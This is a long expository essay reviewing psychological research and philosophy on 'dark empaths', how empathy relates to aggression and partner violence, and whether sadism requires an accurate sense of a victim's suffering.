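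Only 17 low-empathy dark people and 31 dark empaths took this survey. The gap between the two groups is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but its exact size is uncertain. Only nine of these 48 people were men, although men were a majority of both groups in the full sample, so the result may not hold for men.

The scale also measured how often people did these things, not how much damage they did. A dark empath who reads people well might make fewer attempts but succeed more often, or choose the remark that hurts most. Nobody asked the targets, who might have described the damage and reported incidents that the dark empaths did not recognise as aggression or preferred not to admit.

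The claim that dark empaths are dangerous because they are hard to spot remains untested. The New Daily's assurance that they are less physically threatening is also untested because, as Science Focus' *How to spot 'dark empaths'* points out, the researchers measured only indirect aggression.

Among people with dark traits, those who reported more empathy reported far less aggression. This doesn't fit easily with the model in which reading people better makes ill-wishers more harmful, or with Côté and colleagues' finding that Machiavellian people misbehave more when they know more about emotions. One explanation is that the dark empaths' affective empathy holds them back, and outweighs any advantage they get from reading people. They may also care more about others, despite their dark traits. Or they may only think they read people especially well. The study cannot separate these explanations,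 because the dark empaths scored high on both reading and sharing feelings, and the researchers did not measure caring.

The last explanation deserves more attention. The empathy questionnaire asks people whether they are good at predicting how someone will feel, and a vain person's agreement is better evidence of vanity than of insight. The dark empaths did score somewhat higher than the low-empathy group on grandiose exhibitionism, though not under the stricter test.

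In *Empathy at the Heart of Darkness* (2019), an earlier analysis of the same 301 people, Heym, Firth and colleagues separated the effects of the three dark traits instead of comparing groups. People higher in psychopathy scored lower on all five kinds of empathy and reported more of all three kinds of aggression. More Machiavellian people scored lower on online simulation and on responding to feelings in detached settings, but not on perspective-taking, and they tended to use guilt induction in particular. More narcissistic people rated themselves higher on perspective-taking, and narcissism was not linked to aggression once the other two traits were accounted for. In *The relationship between risk, the dark triad traits, and empathy* (2021), Kornilova, Pavlova and Krasavtseva also found less online simulation among more Machiavellian people, in a separate sample of 250.

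People who said they were good at seeing what others feel were neither more nor less aggressive than others. But people who said they tended to imagine themselves in someone else's place, which is called online simulation, were less aggressive on all three measures. Online simulation was also the only one of the five empathy scores that independently predicted aggression. The distinction between these two kinds of cognitive empathy is a little blurred, since five of the nine statements for online simulation come from an older perspective-taking scale. Still, a person may be able to work out what an insult feels like but seldom bother to. Such a person could use the skill to manipulate others, but it would rarely restrain their own aggression.

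### Dark empaths and partner violence

A manipulative partner at home is often harder to avoid than a colleague who makes malicious jokes. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* (Galán, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) used latent profile analysis to compare how different groups treat their partners. The researchers recruited 324 participants, mostly young women in Spain, by sending a survey link to acquaintances on WhatsApp and asking them to pass it on. This time the questionnaires also covered everyday sadism.

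The analysis again produced four groups. One had only 14 people, 12 of them women, who combined high dark traits with high cognitive empathy but not similarly high affective empathy. Galán and colleagues call them "dark cognitive empaths". They are closer than Heym's dark empaths to the popular idea of someone who reads other people's feelings without sharing them.

| Group | People | Physical violence | Psychological violence | Online monitoring and control |
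|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traits, low empathy | 88 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| Dark cognitive empaths | 14 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 19.6 |
| Typical | 166 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| High empathy, low dark traits | 56 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 11.1 |

The low-empathy dark group reported the most physical violence, significantly more than the two groups without high dark traits. The dark cognitive empaths fell in between and did not differ significantly from the low-empathy dark group or the typical group. The two dark groups reported almost the same amount of psychological violence. If cognitive empathy made people with dark traits better at hurting partners emotionally, or more eager to do it, a difference might have appeared, but with 14 people the study could easily have missed one.

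Online monitoring showed the opposite pattern. This scale measures behaviour such as checking when a partner was last connected to a messaging app, and a score of 9 means never doing any of it. The dark cognitive empaths had the highest average, significantly above the two groups without high dark traits. Their lead over the low-empathy dark group was about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. In a group of 14, two or three very jealous people could account for the whole gap.

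The researchers suggest that people who understand a partner's weak points but don't share the partner's distress may use that understanding to control them, especially online, where they don't have to see the effect. They add that they did not measure whether anyone used empathy this way. The behaviour on the scale is not good evidence that people do, since looking up when someone was last online takes no insight. A person who could tell what a partner was thinking might have less need to check.

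Galán and colleagues also worry that programmes for violent partners, which often try to build empathy, might only make some participants better at manipulation. If so, training in perspective-taking should come with work on concern for the partner and responsibility for harm. That is sensible advice in any case, but the study gives little reason to think that perspective-taking training backfires. It did not test any training, and among people with dark traits, those with more cognitive empathy reported, if anything, less physical violence than those with little empathy of either kind.

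### Whether the dark empath is a type

Heym's team stressed in their Medical Xpress article that dark traits lie on a continuum and that everyone has them to some degree. They did not claim that dark empaths are a distinct kind of person, though the phrase "a dark empath" suggests it. A method that sorts people into groups will usually produce some, and it is hard to know when those groups are real.

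*Dark traits from the variable-centered and person-centered approach*, a study of 624 people in Serbia, gives a rule for judging whether groups are distinct types. Groups that differ only in level, such as low, medium and high, are slices of a continuous scale. Types are more plausible when the groups' profiles have different shapes. For the dark traits alone, the best solution was either a single group or a low and a high group, depending on how the researchers measured sadism. They concluded that continuous scores describe dark traits better than types do.

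Heym's two dark groups pass this test, because they have similar dark traits and very different empathy. But the method may have helped to produce them. Suppose a researcher measures the height and weight of a thousand adults and uses a model in which height and weight are unrelated within each group. Because taller people tend to be heavier, the model can fit the data only by splitting the sample into groups such as small, medium and large people, even though people's sizes vary continuously.

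Galán's model had this restriction, and Heym's published fit figures suggest that hers did too. Dark traits tend to correlate with one another, and so do empathy scores. A model that can't allow for these correlations within groups will tend to divide people by darkness and by empathy, into something like a two-by-two grid. Heym's four groups look rather like that. The Serbian researchers allowed the traits to correlate within groups and needed fewer groups, but they did not measure empathy, so their study is not a direct test.

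Later studies have grouped people differently. *The dark tetrad and trait emotional intelligence* (Fino, Popușoi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 311 people in Romania and 222 in the UK about their dark traits and emotional intelligence, and found three groups. One was high in dark traits but only average in emotional intelligence, and no group was high in both. Emotional intelligence includes managing one's own feelings, so a person could be high in empathy but average in emotional intelligence. The paper, which Heym co-wrote, calls the dark empath a "novel yet controversial" construct. *The Sociable and the Deviant* (2025) used a broader set of personality traits and identified five groups among 792 people, including an "all-round malevolent" group and a "social narcissist" group.

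The largest of these studies, *Beyond good and evil* (Skvarc, Patafio and colleagues, 2026), measured something closer to goodwill instead of empathy. It surveyed 2,332 Australians about dark traits and three benevolent ones: faith in humanity, valuing other people, and treating them honestly instead of using them. About 21% of people were high in benevolence and low in dark traits, 9% were the reverse, and 71% were moderate on everything. No group was high on both. An earlier study by Neumann and colleagues found the same three groups.

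This doesn't refute Heym, because a person can feel what others feel without valuing them. That may even help explain the difference, since people with dark traits can score high for reading and sharing feelings but apparently have a high regard for others much less often. But the wording of the questionnaires contributes to this pattern. One of the benevolent statements is "I prefer honesty over charm", and few people who use flattery to get their way would agree with it.

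Researchers could use each person's scores, rather than sorting people into types, to test whether the link between dark traits and harm weakens or strengthens as empathy rises. They would need separate measures of reading other people's feelings, sharing them and caring about them. Heym and colleagues had some of these scores in 2019, but used them instead to test whether low empathy explains why people with dark traits are more aggressive.

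## When sharing another's feelings restrains harm and when it drives harm

Dark empaths report much less aggression than other people with dark traits, possibly because they feel some of the distress they cause. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that a victim's distress can stop an attacker almost automatically. If he was right, people who share others' feelings should do less harm.

### From a frightened face to a halted attack

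Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent shows submission. Blair suggested that humans have a similar reflex, the *violence inhibition mechanism*. *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* (Blair, Marsh and colleagues, 2006) explains how it was supposed to work.

Suppose a boy is hitting his younger brother, and the brother looks frightened. The frightened face catches the boy's attention, raises his heart rate and activates the threat response in his brainstem, which usually makes a person freeze, so he stops. A sad or fearful face sets off this reflex in any situation, so the boy doesn't have to work out what his brother is thinking or even notice that violence is going on.

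The boy also learns from his brother's fear. His brain pairs it with the act that caused it, until even the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant. He can then hold back before anyone looks frightened. Blair argues in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* that a victim's distress teaches this lesson better than physical punishment does. The victim is nearly always present when the child misbehaves, but the parent often is not, so a child who is smacked may learn to associate the pain with the parent instead of with hitting.

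Unpleasant arousal at someone's fear is affective empathy in the broad sense.

By the age of 39 months, children distinguish between acts that hurt a victim and acts that only break a rule, such as talking in class. In a 1985 study that Blair and colleagues cite, Judith Smetana invented a misdeed called "dool". Children judged dool as they would hitting when they heard that X had done it and made Y cry, but more like talking in class when they heard that the teacher had told X off.

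People with psychopathy differ at several of these steps. According to Blair, their bodies react less to sad and fearful faces. They are also less likely to distinguish harm from rule-breaking when asked to imagine that no rule forbids the act. Parenting that encourages empathy makes most children less likely to behave antisocially, but not children with the emotional problems typical of psychopathy. Camara (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Empathy and Aggression across the Psychopathy Spectrum*, found a milder version of this pattern in the general population. People with more callous traits reported less affective empathy and more premeditated aggression, and their brains responded less to pictures of others in pain.

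Together, these findings are good evidence that shared distress restrains people, but the theory has needed repairs. The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that an aversion to distress cannot fully explain moral judgement, because earthquakes cause distress and nobody thinks they are morally wrong.

Blair and two co-authors later replaced the theory, as Levy explains in a 2005 review of their book *The Psychopath*, partly because people with psychopathy also react weakly to threats against themselves. When researchers count down to an electric shock, psychopathic offenders start sweating later than most other offenders and sweat less. Their weak response to a victim's fear may therefore be part of a wider difficulty in learning from unpleasant events. The new theory, the integrated emotion systems model, still gives the victim's distress a central role in teaching children not to hurt others,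 but evidence from psychopathy no longer singles out empathy as what people with the condition lack.

*Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* used brain imaging to compare offenders who had psychopathic traits with other people as they saw and heard emotional expressions. The offenders' brains responded less to every expression except crying, which is puzzling because crying is one of the clearest signs of distress. However, the differences were mainly in regions that handle touch and movement, while Blair's newer theory is mostly about the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning.

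### Why restraint reduces harm without ending it

In the model with *w*, a person who shares a victim's distress feels a fraction *w* of the victim's loss as his own. Suppose an act would gain him 5 units and the victim would lose 8. If his *w* is 0.3, he feels a loss of 2.4 and goes ahead, but at 0.7 he feels a loss of 5.6 and stops. The tipping point is 0.625, so raising his *w* from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the loss he feels without preventing the act.

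An increase in empathy that is too small to change his decision in one case still makes a difference over many temptations. Suppose he has many chances to do the same harm, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 10. At a *w* of 0.3, he takes every chance worth more than 2.4, or 76% of them. At a *w* of 0.7, he takes 44%, so the extra empathy prevents a good deal of harm but leaves much of it in place.

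This sum treats shared distress and empathic concern alike, but they can have different effects when the victim is out of sight. The boy's reflex depends on seeing a frightened face. A romance fraudster like Richard Dorpe works mostly by message, where someone who minds distress only when he sees it can avoid the discomfort by not looking. If Dorpe wanted the widow to be all right for her own sake, he would have a reason to stop whether or not he could see her.

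### A surprisingly weak correlation

If empathy restrains people, those with more of it should be less aggressive. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, tested this by combining 106 results from published and unpublished studies of adults, including students and criminals. The average correlation between empathy and aggression was only −0.11. It was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression.

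A correlation of −0.11 means differences in empathy account for about 1% of the differences in aggression. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 46.5% of people with above-average empathy are also above average in aggression, compared with 53.5% of those with below-average empathy. Using empathy scores to guess who is aggressive would therefore be only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin. Vachon and his co-authors found such a weak link surprising because many treatments for violent offenders try to build empathy.

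Poor measurement probably explains part of the weak correlation between empathy and aggression. Most of the studies relied on a small number of questionnaires, which are easy to fake. In *Empathy Faking in Psychopathic Offenders*, 81 male detainees answered empathy questionnaires both honestly and with the aim of making a good impression, and they easily produced high scores when they wanted to look good. Errors in honest answers also weaken a correlation. If the empathy and aggression questionnaires each correlated at 0.6 with what they are supposed to measure, and their errors were unrelated, a true correlation of −0.31 would show up as −0.11. Even a correlation of −0.31 would leave most of the variation in aggression unexplained.

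Questionnaires also differ in which part of empathy they measure. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) combined 38 studies with 6,631 participants and found that offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than other people on cognitive empathy, but only 0.19 lower on affective empathy. If people offended mainly because they failed to share others' distress, we would expect the larger difference to be in affective empathy. Tests of cognitive empathy may partly measure intelligence or schooling, and many crimes have no victim in view, so the comparison isn't decisive. But it is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that the typical offender reads people well and feels nothing.

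A more basic reason for the weak link is that restraint matters only when someone is tempted to do harm. Most people with little empathy have no particular wish to hurt anyone on a given day, so they score low on aggression anyway. Even among people with psychopathy, Blair and his co-authors argue, violence depends on whether someone has other ways of getting what he wants, as a clever, well-connected person may. According to Levy, they therefore expect intelligence and social position to affect the risk of violence too.

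Much aggression also comes from anger or fear. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (Stein, Gehrer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts Blair's newer model with one in which aggressive people tend to see ambiguous faces as angry. A man who makes that mistake in a bar believes he is about to be attacked, so even if he can respond to fear in others, he doesn't see any.

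None of this shows that the true effect is large. Vachon and his co-authors checked several features of the studies that might have hidden a stronger link, and these made little difference. They also suggested that researchers need a new way to measure empathy.

### Psychopathic offenders who were asked to empathise

A questionnaire or test may show that a person is able to empathise without showing how often he does so. A 2013 experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues showed this difference. The Dutch justice system allowed 18 offenders with psychopathy to travel under guard to a brain scanner in Groningen. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, which reprints the press release, describes the three parts of the study.

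The offenders first watched short films of two hands touching in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked them to watch as they would a favourite film. They then showed the offenders the clips again and asked them to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, the researchers did similar things to the offenders' own hands to see which brain regions became active when they had the experience themselves.

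During the first viewing, brain regions involved in the offenders' own actions, sensations and emotions were less active than in a comparison group. After the instruction to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. In Live Science's *Coldhearted Psychopaths Feel Empathy Too*, Christian Keysers, the senior researcher, said, "They seem to have a switch they can turn on and off." According to the press release, however, nobody has established whether these offenders turn their empathy on and off on their own when it suits them.

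In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014), Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, who had also worked on the study, drew on it to distinguish the *ability* to empathise from the *propensity* to do so. They suggest that propensity may better predict whether people help at a cost to themselves. The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose a man's *w* is 0.7 when he empathises and zero when he doesn't, and he empathises on one occasion in five. He will commit the act that gains him 5 and costs the victim 8 four times out of five. Yet a researcher who asked him to empathise as well as he could would record a *w* of 0.7 and might be puzzled by his violence. Heym's data fit this distinction fairly well, since people who said they *tended* to imagine themselves in someone else's place were less aggressive, while those who said they were *good* at seeing what others feel were not.

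Earlier research often missed the distinction because it measured only spontaneous reactions. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) points out that in most studies, people with psychopathy were only shown pictures or played sounds. A weak reaction under those conditions doesn't show that a person is incapable of a stronger one.

Another imaging study had less hopeful results. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at photographs of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. The 37 men with high psychopathy scores had typical brain responses when they imagined their own pain but abnormal ones when they imagined another person's. The more callous a man was, the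 less his amygdala and insula responded to the other person's pain.

The two results may be compatible. Meffert asked offenders to "feel with" a hand on the screen, and the easiest way to do this may be to imagine that the hand is one's own. That is closer to Decety's first task, which the psychopathic prisoners managed normally, than to his second. If the offenders did this, they could still use another person's situation to imagine their own pain, but that ability may not include caring that the other person is in pain.

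*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* adds that Meffert's evidence is purely neural, so any claim about what the offenders understood or felt is somewhat speculative. The viewing order matters too, because the offenders always watched the clips without the instruction first. Meffert's team hoped that therapists could make the existing capacity more automatic rather than create one, but did not know how. An offender who became better at imagining pain on request would not necessarily do so when tempted to cause it.

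### When sharing one person's feelings hurts another

Besides the attacker and the victim, Breithaupt considers the bystander who picks a side and then comes to share its feelings. He suggests that the bystander's quick first judgement may be too weak to prompt action, and that empathy then strengthens it.

Representing this in the model requires two weights, one for each side. Suppose an attack would benefit the bystander's friend by 6 units, harm the friend's rival by 8 and cause the bystander 1 unit of trouble. If the bystander's *w* is 0.3 for both, the attack is worth 1.8 − 2.4 − 1 = −1.6 to him, so he stays out. If his *w* for the friend rises to 0.7 and his *w* for the rival stays at 0.3, the attack is worth 4.2 − 2.4 − 1 = 0.8, and he joins in.

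Breithaupt's bystander also comes to dislike the other side. If his *w* for the rival falls to −0.2, the rival's loss becomes a benefit to him worth 1.6, which is more than he loses by attacking. He will then attack even when it doesn't help the friend. This matters to anyone trying to settle a conflict, because making the friend safe should stop someone who harms the rival only to protect the friend, but may not stop someone who has come to hate the rival.

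In 2014, Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin tested the connection between empathy and aggression. Participants learned about a stranger who was short of money and competing for a prize. The researchers varied whether the stranger seemed distressed and whether participants tried to imagine the stranger's feelings. Participants then chose how much hot sauce the stranger's competitor, who had done nothing wrong, would have to eat. Empathy for the stranger led participants to choose larger amounts, but the effect depended on which variants of two hormone-receptor genes they carried and, for one of the genes, on whether the stranger seemed distressed.

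This is better evidence that empathy can cause harm than any story about terrorists, because the experimenters varied the empathy themselves. The genetic result calls for caution because effects that depend on a single gene variant in a small sample have often failed to replicate. The experiment also doesn't show which weight changed. If participants thought a burning mouth would make the competitor perform worse, they may have wanted only to help the stranger win.

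Breithaupt's examples are larger in scale but less controlled. In a 2019 NPR interview with Lambert, *Does Empathy Have A Dark Side?*, he describes how schools in Northern Ireland tried in the early 2000s to reconcile Catholic and Protestant pupils by teaching the history of both sides with empathy. Follow-up studies found the new generation more polarised than the one before, and the schools abandoned the project. Breithaupt thinks pupils learned there are always two sides and then empathised with their own. That is plausible, but lessons about past atrocities might inflame pupils for other reasons, and comparing generations cannot separate the effect of the lessons from the effects of other changes.

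He also suggests that many terrorists are moved by the suffering of a group they identify with. Empathy might motivate them without explaining why a few people act on it violently, since vast numbers of people feel for the same groups and never attack anyone.

In a more ordinary case that Camara mentions, many people eagerly looked forward to the execution of the serial killer Ted Bundy and did not care whether he suffered. Sympathy for the women he murdered would be enough to produce that reaction, and few of these people would have thought of themselves as cruel.

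Empathy can also do damage when there is no opponent. According to Breithaupt, some people who help refugees or famine victims identify less with the person in need than with the heroic helper. They expect thanks, and may become resentful if none comes. He offers this as an explanation for why enthusiasm for refugees in Germany gave way to hostility after 2015. He also gives the example of helicopter parents, who live through their child's successes and may steer the child towards the life they want to experience, without asking what the child wants.

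Taking sides is sometimes right, as when a child stands up for a bullied classmate. *The relation of empathy and defending in bullying* combined 20 studies and found correlations of 0.31 to 0.33 between empathy and defending, about three times the size of the correlation Vachon found between empathy and aggression. The comparison is rough because one set of studies looked at bullying and the other at aggression in adults. Still, empathy may be better at getting people to side with a victim than at stopping them from attacking someone themselves. Breithaupt told Lambert that in most cases empathy does more good than harm.

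### Whether empathy is too partial to guide anyone

The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom object to empathy even when it leads to kindness. As Breithaupt summarises Bloom's argument, empathy works like a spotlight that briefly picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People will give money to a hungry child in an advertisement but remain unmoved by thousands in a famine. Prinz similarly concludes that there are too many exceptions to the rule that empathy supports good moral decisions. Breithaupt adds that jurors may side with whoever best attracts their empathy rather than whoever is in the right.

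The harm here is mostly neglect, because the donor's money does less good than it would for the famine victims. Bloom's alternative is "rational compassion", in which people care about others but decide by reflection whom to help.

Daniel Batson's research provides part of a reply. Bloom mainly criticizes emotional empathy, which is closer to shared feeling than to the empathic concern that Batson studied. Rational compassion also needs a motive, since a person who cares about nobody can reflect indefinitely without helping anyone. Empathic concern is an obvious candidate for that motive, so one can accept much of Bloom's criticism of shared feeling and still think Batson is right about what makes people help.

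But concern is partial too, as Batson himself showed. In a 1995 experiment, he and his colleagues told students about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. The students could move her ahead of other children who needed the help more or had waited longer. Of those who tried to imagine Sheri's feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who tried to stay objective. Batson concluded that altruism and fairness are different motives, and that altruism can conflict with fairness just as self-interest can.

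So his reply defends the sincerity of people who feel concern, but not their judgement about who should come first. Bloom could point out that the objective students treated the other children better. But those students had information that most bystanders lack, because the charity had already worked out who was waiting and how badly each child needed help. Without such a list, a person who feels nothing for Sheri may not look for the other children either.

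## Whether sadism needs an accurate sense of the victim's suffering

Unlike someone who moves Sheri up the list ahead of other children, a sadist wants his victim to suffer, so it seems he must have some awareness of what the victim feels. Several writers have concluded that sadism depends on empathy.

### The argument from sadism

In 2011 someone put the point to the website AskPhilosophers. People often say that sadistic criminals lack empathy, but surely a sadist has to understand the pain he inflicts in order to enjoy it, and isn't that understanding a kind of empathy? Written out in steps, the argument is:

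1. A sadist enjoys another person's suffering as suffering, and not just for something that comes with it.
2. Nobody can enjoy something as suffering without representing it as suffering, in perception or in thought.
3. So a sadist must grasp what the victim feels.
4. Grasping what another person feels is cognitive empathy, so sadism is impossible without cognitive empathy.

The philosopher Taliaferro (2011) replied that the answer depended on whether "empathy" includes caring or just means "feeling with" someone. Cognitive empathy requires neither, so his reply does not refute the argument. In its description of Breithaupt's *The Dark Sides of Empathy* (2019), the publisher also endorses the argument's conclusion, calling the ability to empathise a prerequisite for deliberate humiliation and cruelty.

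In *The Nature of Sympathy*, Max Scheler argued that a cruel man senses his victim's pain and enjoys it more as he senses it growing. He contrasted the cruel man with an insensitive man, who is too absorbed in his own feelings to take in anyone else's, and a brutal man, who notices other people's feelings but disregards them. If a brutal man knocked a woman over while pushing through a crowd, he would keep walking, whereas a cruel man would stop to watch and be disappointed if she got up unhurt.

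Scheler held that we can recognise a feeling without reacting emotionally ourselves (*A critique of the crowd psychological heritage in early sociology*). In *Sympathy and the Non-human*, Dillard-Wright (2007) describes Scheler's view that we see shame directly in a blush and joy in laughter, much as a baby recognises its mother's anger. On this view, a cruel man could see pain in a face just as directly.

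### Whether anyone enjoys suffering for its own sake

Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the argument's premise. He defined cruelty as "little sense of the calamity of others", which he thought came from feeling secure in one's own fortune. He thought no one could take pleasure in other people's great harms without some further purpose. If he was right, cruelty is a shortage of empathy, and the sadist in the argument does not exist. *Thinking of the Shadow*, a short history of ideas about cruelty, quotes a similar doubt from David Hume, who wrote that disinterested malice had perhaps never existed in anyone.

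These doubts are partly justified, because much apparent sadism has another explanation. A schoolboy who torments a younger child may enjoy feeling powerful. Someone who slows down to look at a car crash may enjoy the excitement, or the relief of being safe. We can test for this by imagining that the person gets the same benefit without anyone suffering. If the schoolboy would be just as happy captaining the football team, he enjoys power, and the younger child's misery is only his way of getting it. The philosopher Noah Lemos, quoted in *The instantiation of values*, distinguishes between being pleased and being pleased *that someone is suffering*.

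Hobbes also wrote that people who take revenge with no thought of deterrence or future benefit are glorying in another's hurt, and that this too is commonly called cruelty. He could reconcile the two passages, since he thought of glorying as joy in one's own power. But a man can also show his power by pardoning an enemy, so if he prefers to hurt the enemy, the pain is probably part of what he wants.

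Michel de Montaigne, writing several decades before Hobbes, said he had the same doubt until he saw people commit murder for the mere pleasure of it. Modern evidence also makes Hobbes's position difficult to hold, since people who score high on sadism will put in extra effort to make someone suffer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*. A sceptic could always suggest a hidden motive, such as excitement, but would have to explain why the excitement so often requires a victim.

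Part of the disagreement is about the word "cruelty". Seneca used it for excessive harshness in punishment, and called pleasure in torture savagery, or even madness. The philosopher Tom Regan later distinguished *sadistic cruelty*, which involves enjoying another's suffering, from *brutal cruelty*, which involves indifference to it. A landlord who evicts a family in midwinter and never thinks of them again is brutally cruel. Hobbes described such people quite well, and they need no empathy, so the argument applies only to sadistic cruelty.

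### A sadist fooled by an actor

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants thought they were giving electric shocks to another volunteer, who was really an accomplice of the experimenters and received no shocks. If a sadist had taken part and relished every cry, his pleasure would have been real and sadistic, although nobody was in pain.

The model with *w* gives the same result because it uses the agent's *estimate* of the other person's welfare. If the sadist has a *w* of −0.5 and thinks a shock lowers the volunteer's welfare by 10 units, giving the shock is worth 5 units to him, even though it actually does the volunteer no harm. Mayes, in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, similarly argues that a false perception of injury can be as rewarding as a true one. By contrast, a creature gets no such reward from an injury it never notices, even if it benefits because the injury killed a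 competitor for food.

The argument therefore goes wrong between steps 2 and 3. To enjoy something as suffering, a person has to represent it as suffering, but he can do that mistakenly, whereas "grasping" what someone feels implies getting it right. Scheler's theory needs a similar correction. The sadist cannot see pain in the accomplice's behaviour, because there is none, but seeming to see it is enough to give him pleasure.

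Sadists can also enjoy suffering that they aren't sure is happening. Online trolls sometimes send flashing images to people with photosensitive epilepsy, hoping to set off a seizure. A troll may never find out whether anyone had one, so he presumably enjoys the thought that someone might. People can even enjoy cruel fantasies in which they know that nobody is suffering. Mayes leaves fantasies and violent films out of his definition of cruelty for now, and suggests that research on the brain's reward system should settle whether to include them. His caution is reasonable, because many people who enjoy a film villain's painful death would be horrified to witness a real one.

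Still, it matters to a sadist whether the suffering is real. If Milgram's sadist met the accomplice afterwards and found him unhurt and cheerful, he would probably feel cheated, because he wanted someone to suffer and not merely to think that someone was suffering. Similarly, a father may be delighted by a letter saying that his daughter has passed her exams, but if the school sent it to the wrong family, he has not got what he wanted. Mayes observes that someone who enjoys hurting others is disappointed when a victim shows no pain, or responds with compassion or amusement. A sadist therefore has a motive to check his impressions of the victim, and he also needs them to be accurate in order to cause real suffering and choose the worst torment.

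A man who believes that laughter is a sign of agony, and who tells people jokes in order to torture them, is a sadist even if his victims enjoy the jokes. But he still has to know that agony feels bad and that people try to escape it, and it is hard to see how he could have learned this without ever having recognised suffering correctly. A man with no idea that other people had feelings could not enjoy their suffering, though he could break their bones and might like the sound.

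Sadism requires a general ability to think of others as suffering, which cognitive empathy also requires. But it does not require cognitive empathy on any particular occasion, and a sadist may be a very poor judge of what his victims feel. The claim that sadism is impossible without empathy is true only if "empathy" means this basic ability, which nearly everyone has, so the claim gives no reason to expect sadists to be unusually perceptive.

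### Cruelty without any thought of suffering

Mayes argues that even this requirement is too strict. He is criticizing Victor Nell, who defined cruelty as the deliberate infliction of pain, often with delight but sometimes with indifference. Nell thought an animal could be cruel only if it could attribute mental states to its victim and wanted to cause suffering, so he concluded that only humans are cruel. Several scientists who commented on his article disagreed. One wondered whether a cat that plays with a mouse savours its distress, and another thought chimpanzees showed signs of cruelty when they went on biting and beating a rival.

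Mayes thinks a definition of cruelty should not settle this question before anyone has studied the animals concerned. He proposes defining cruelty as "a creature's disposition to be rewarded by the perception of injury". The injury may be physical or emotional, and the creature need not have caused it or have any idea what it feels like.

To support this, Mayes imagines two brothers. Seth gets immense pleasure from doing things that hurt people, especially when he does not think about their suffering. When his mother makes him think about it, he feels bad for his victims. Cyrus is always keenly aware of the suffering he causes. His pleasure depends on this awareness, and without it he would not bother to hurt anyone. Mayes expects most readers to call both brothers cruel, and sees no scientific reason to draw a sharp line between them. He thinks anyone who enjoys winning until they consider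 how the losers feel is a little like Seth.

Seth enjoys hurting others without dwelling on their suffering, and ordinary speakers would call him cruel. But he is not a counterexample to the argument from sadism, because he does not enjoy the suffering itself, and thinking about it spoils his fun. The argument is about people like Cyrus. Mayes concedes that cruelty with a deliberate intention to injure takes far more brain power and may be unique to humans.

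The difference between the brothers would also matter to anyone trying to stop them. Teaching Seth how victims feel might be enough to stop him, but Cyrus would enjoy the lesson and might learn new ways to hurt people from it.

Mayes's definition also has difficulties. A hungry lion presumably finds the sight of a wounded antelope rewarding, but perhaps only because it signals food. Calling the lion cruel seems to miss something, even for scientific purposes. The definition also works better for wounds than for humiliation. A creature can see blood without any idea of what its victim feels, but a humiliated person may have no visible injury. To enjoy the humiliation, rather than just the red face, an onlooker has to think that the person feels humiliated.

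### Knowing that it hurts and thinking that it matters

Statman (2022) argues in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake* that sadists need not understand that their victims' suffering matters morally. Cruelty, for him, is a disposition to delight in the very infliction of suffering, which he identifies with what psychologists call everyday sadism. A man who enjoys beating his dog may sincerely believe that animals do not count morally, but he is still cruel as long as he thinks the dog is in pain and delights in causing it.

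Some forms of torment seem to be exceptions. Guards who make a prisoner crawl and bark are trying to degrade him, and there would be no point in doing the same to a dog. To degrade the prisoner, they need to believe that he cares about his dignity. But they can think he has no right to it, and may enjoy the spectacle more for that reason.

Statman also argues that calling someone cruel does not depend on judging the act to be wrong, and that actions are not always a reliable sign of cruelty. Two executioners might carry out the same lawful sentence in the same way, one dreading the work and the other looking forward to it. On this view, only the second is cruel, whatever one thinks of the death penalty, and a witness might not be able to tell them apart.

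Taliaferro questions the argument from sadism by asking whether a criminal could still go through with a sadistic act if he fully understood it, including how it affected everyone. Plato and Aristotle thought that wrongdoing involves some kind of ignorance, and Taliaferro is inclined to side with Plato. If they are right, a sadist needs to understand his victim's pain well enough to enjoy it, but would stop if he fully understood what he was doing.

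This describes Seth rather well. Cyrus is harder to explain this way, since he is already keenly aware of the suffering and carries on. A Platonist could answer that Cyrus must still not understand how much the suffering matters. But if understanding that requires being moved to stop, then by definition no sadist fully understands, and we would learn nothing from the claim about how well sadists know what their victims feel.

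### Whether the sadist must share the pain

A sadist can represent his victim's pain without feeling pain himself. *In the mood of the other* illustrates Scheler's distinctions with a person who feels joy at a friend's pleasure in eating cake. The joy differs in quality from the friend's pleasure, and its object is that pleasure rather than the cake, which the person doesn't have to taste. Likewise, a sadist can respond to his victim's pain with pleasure without sharing the pain.

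If the sadist shares the victim's pain, it should spoil his enjoyment. Suppose the victim loses 10 units of welfare, which gives the sadist 8 units of delight and 3 of shared distress. He gains 5 units overall, but would gain 8 if he shared none of the distress. For most people the distress outweighs the delight, as Blair's theory predicts and the commentary *A murky portrait of human cruelty* concludes from a review of research.

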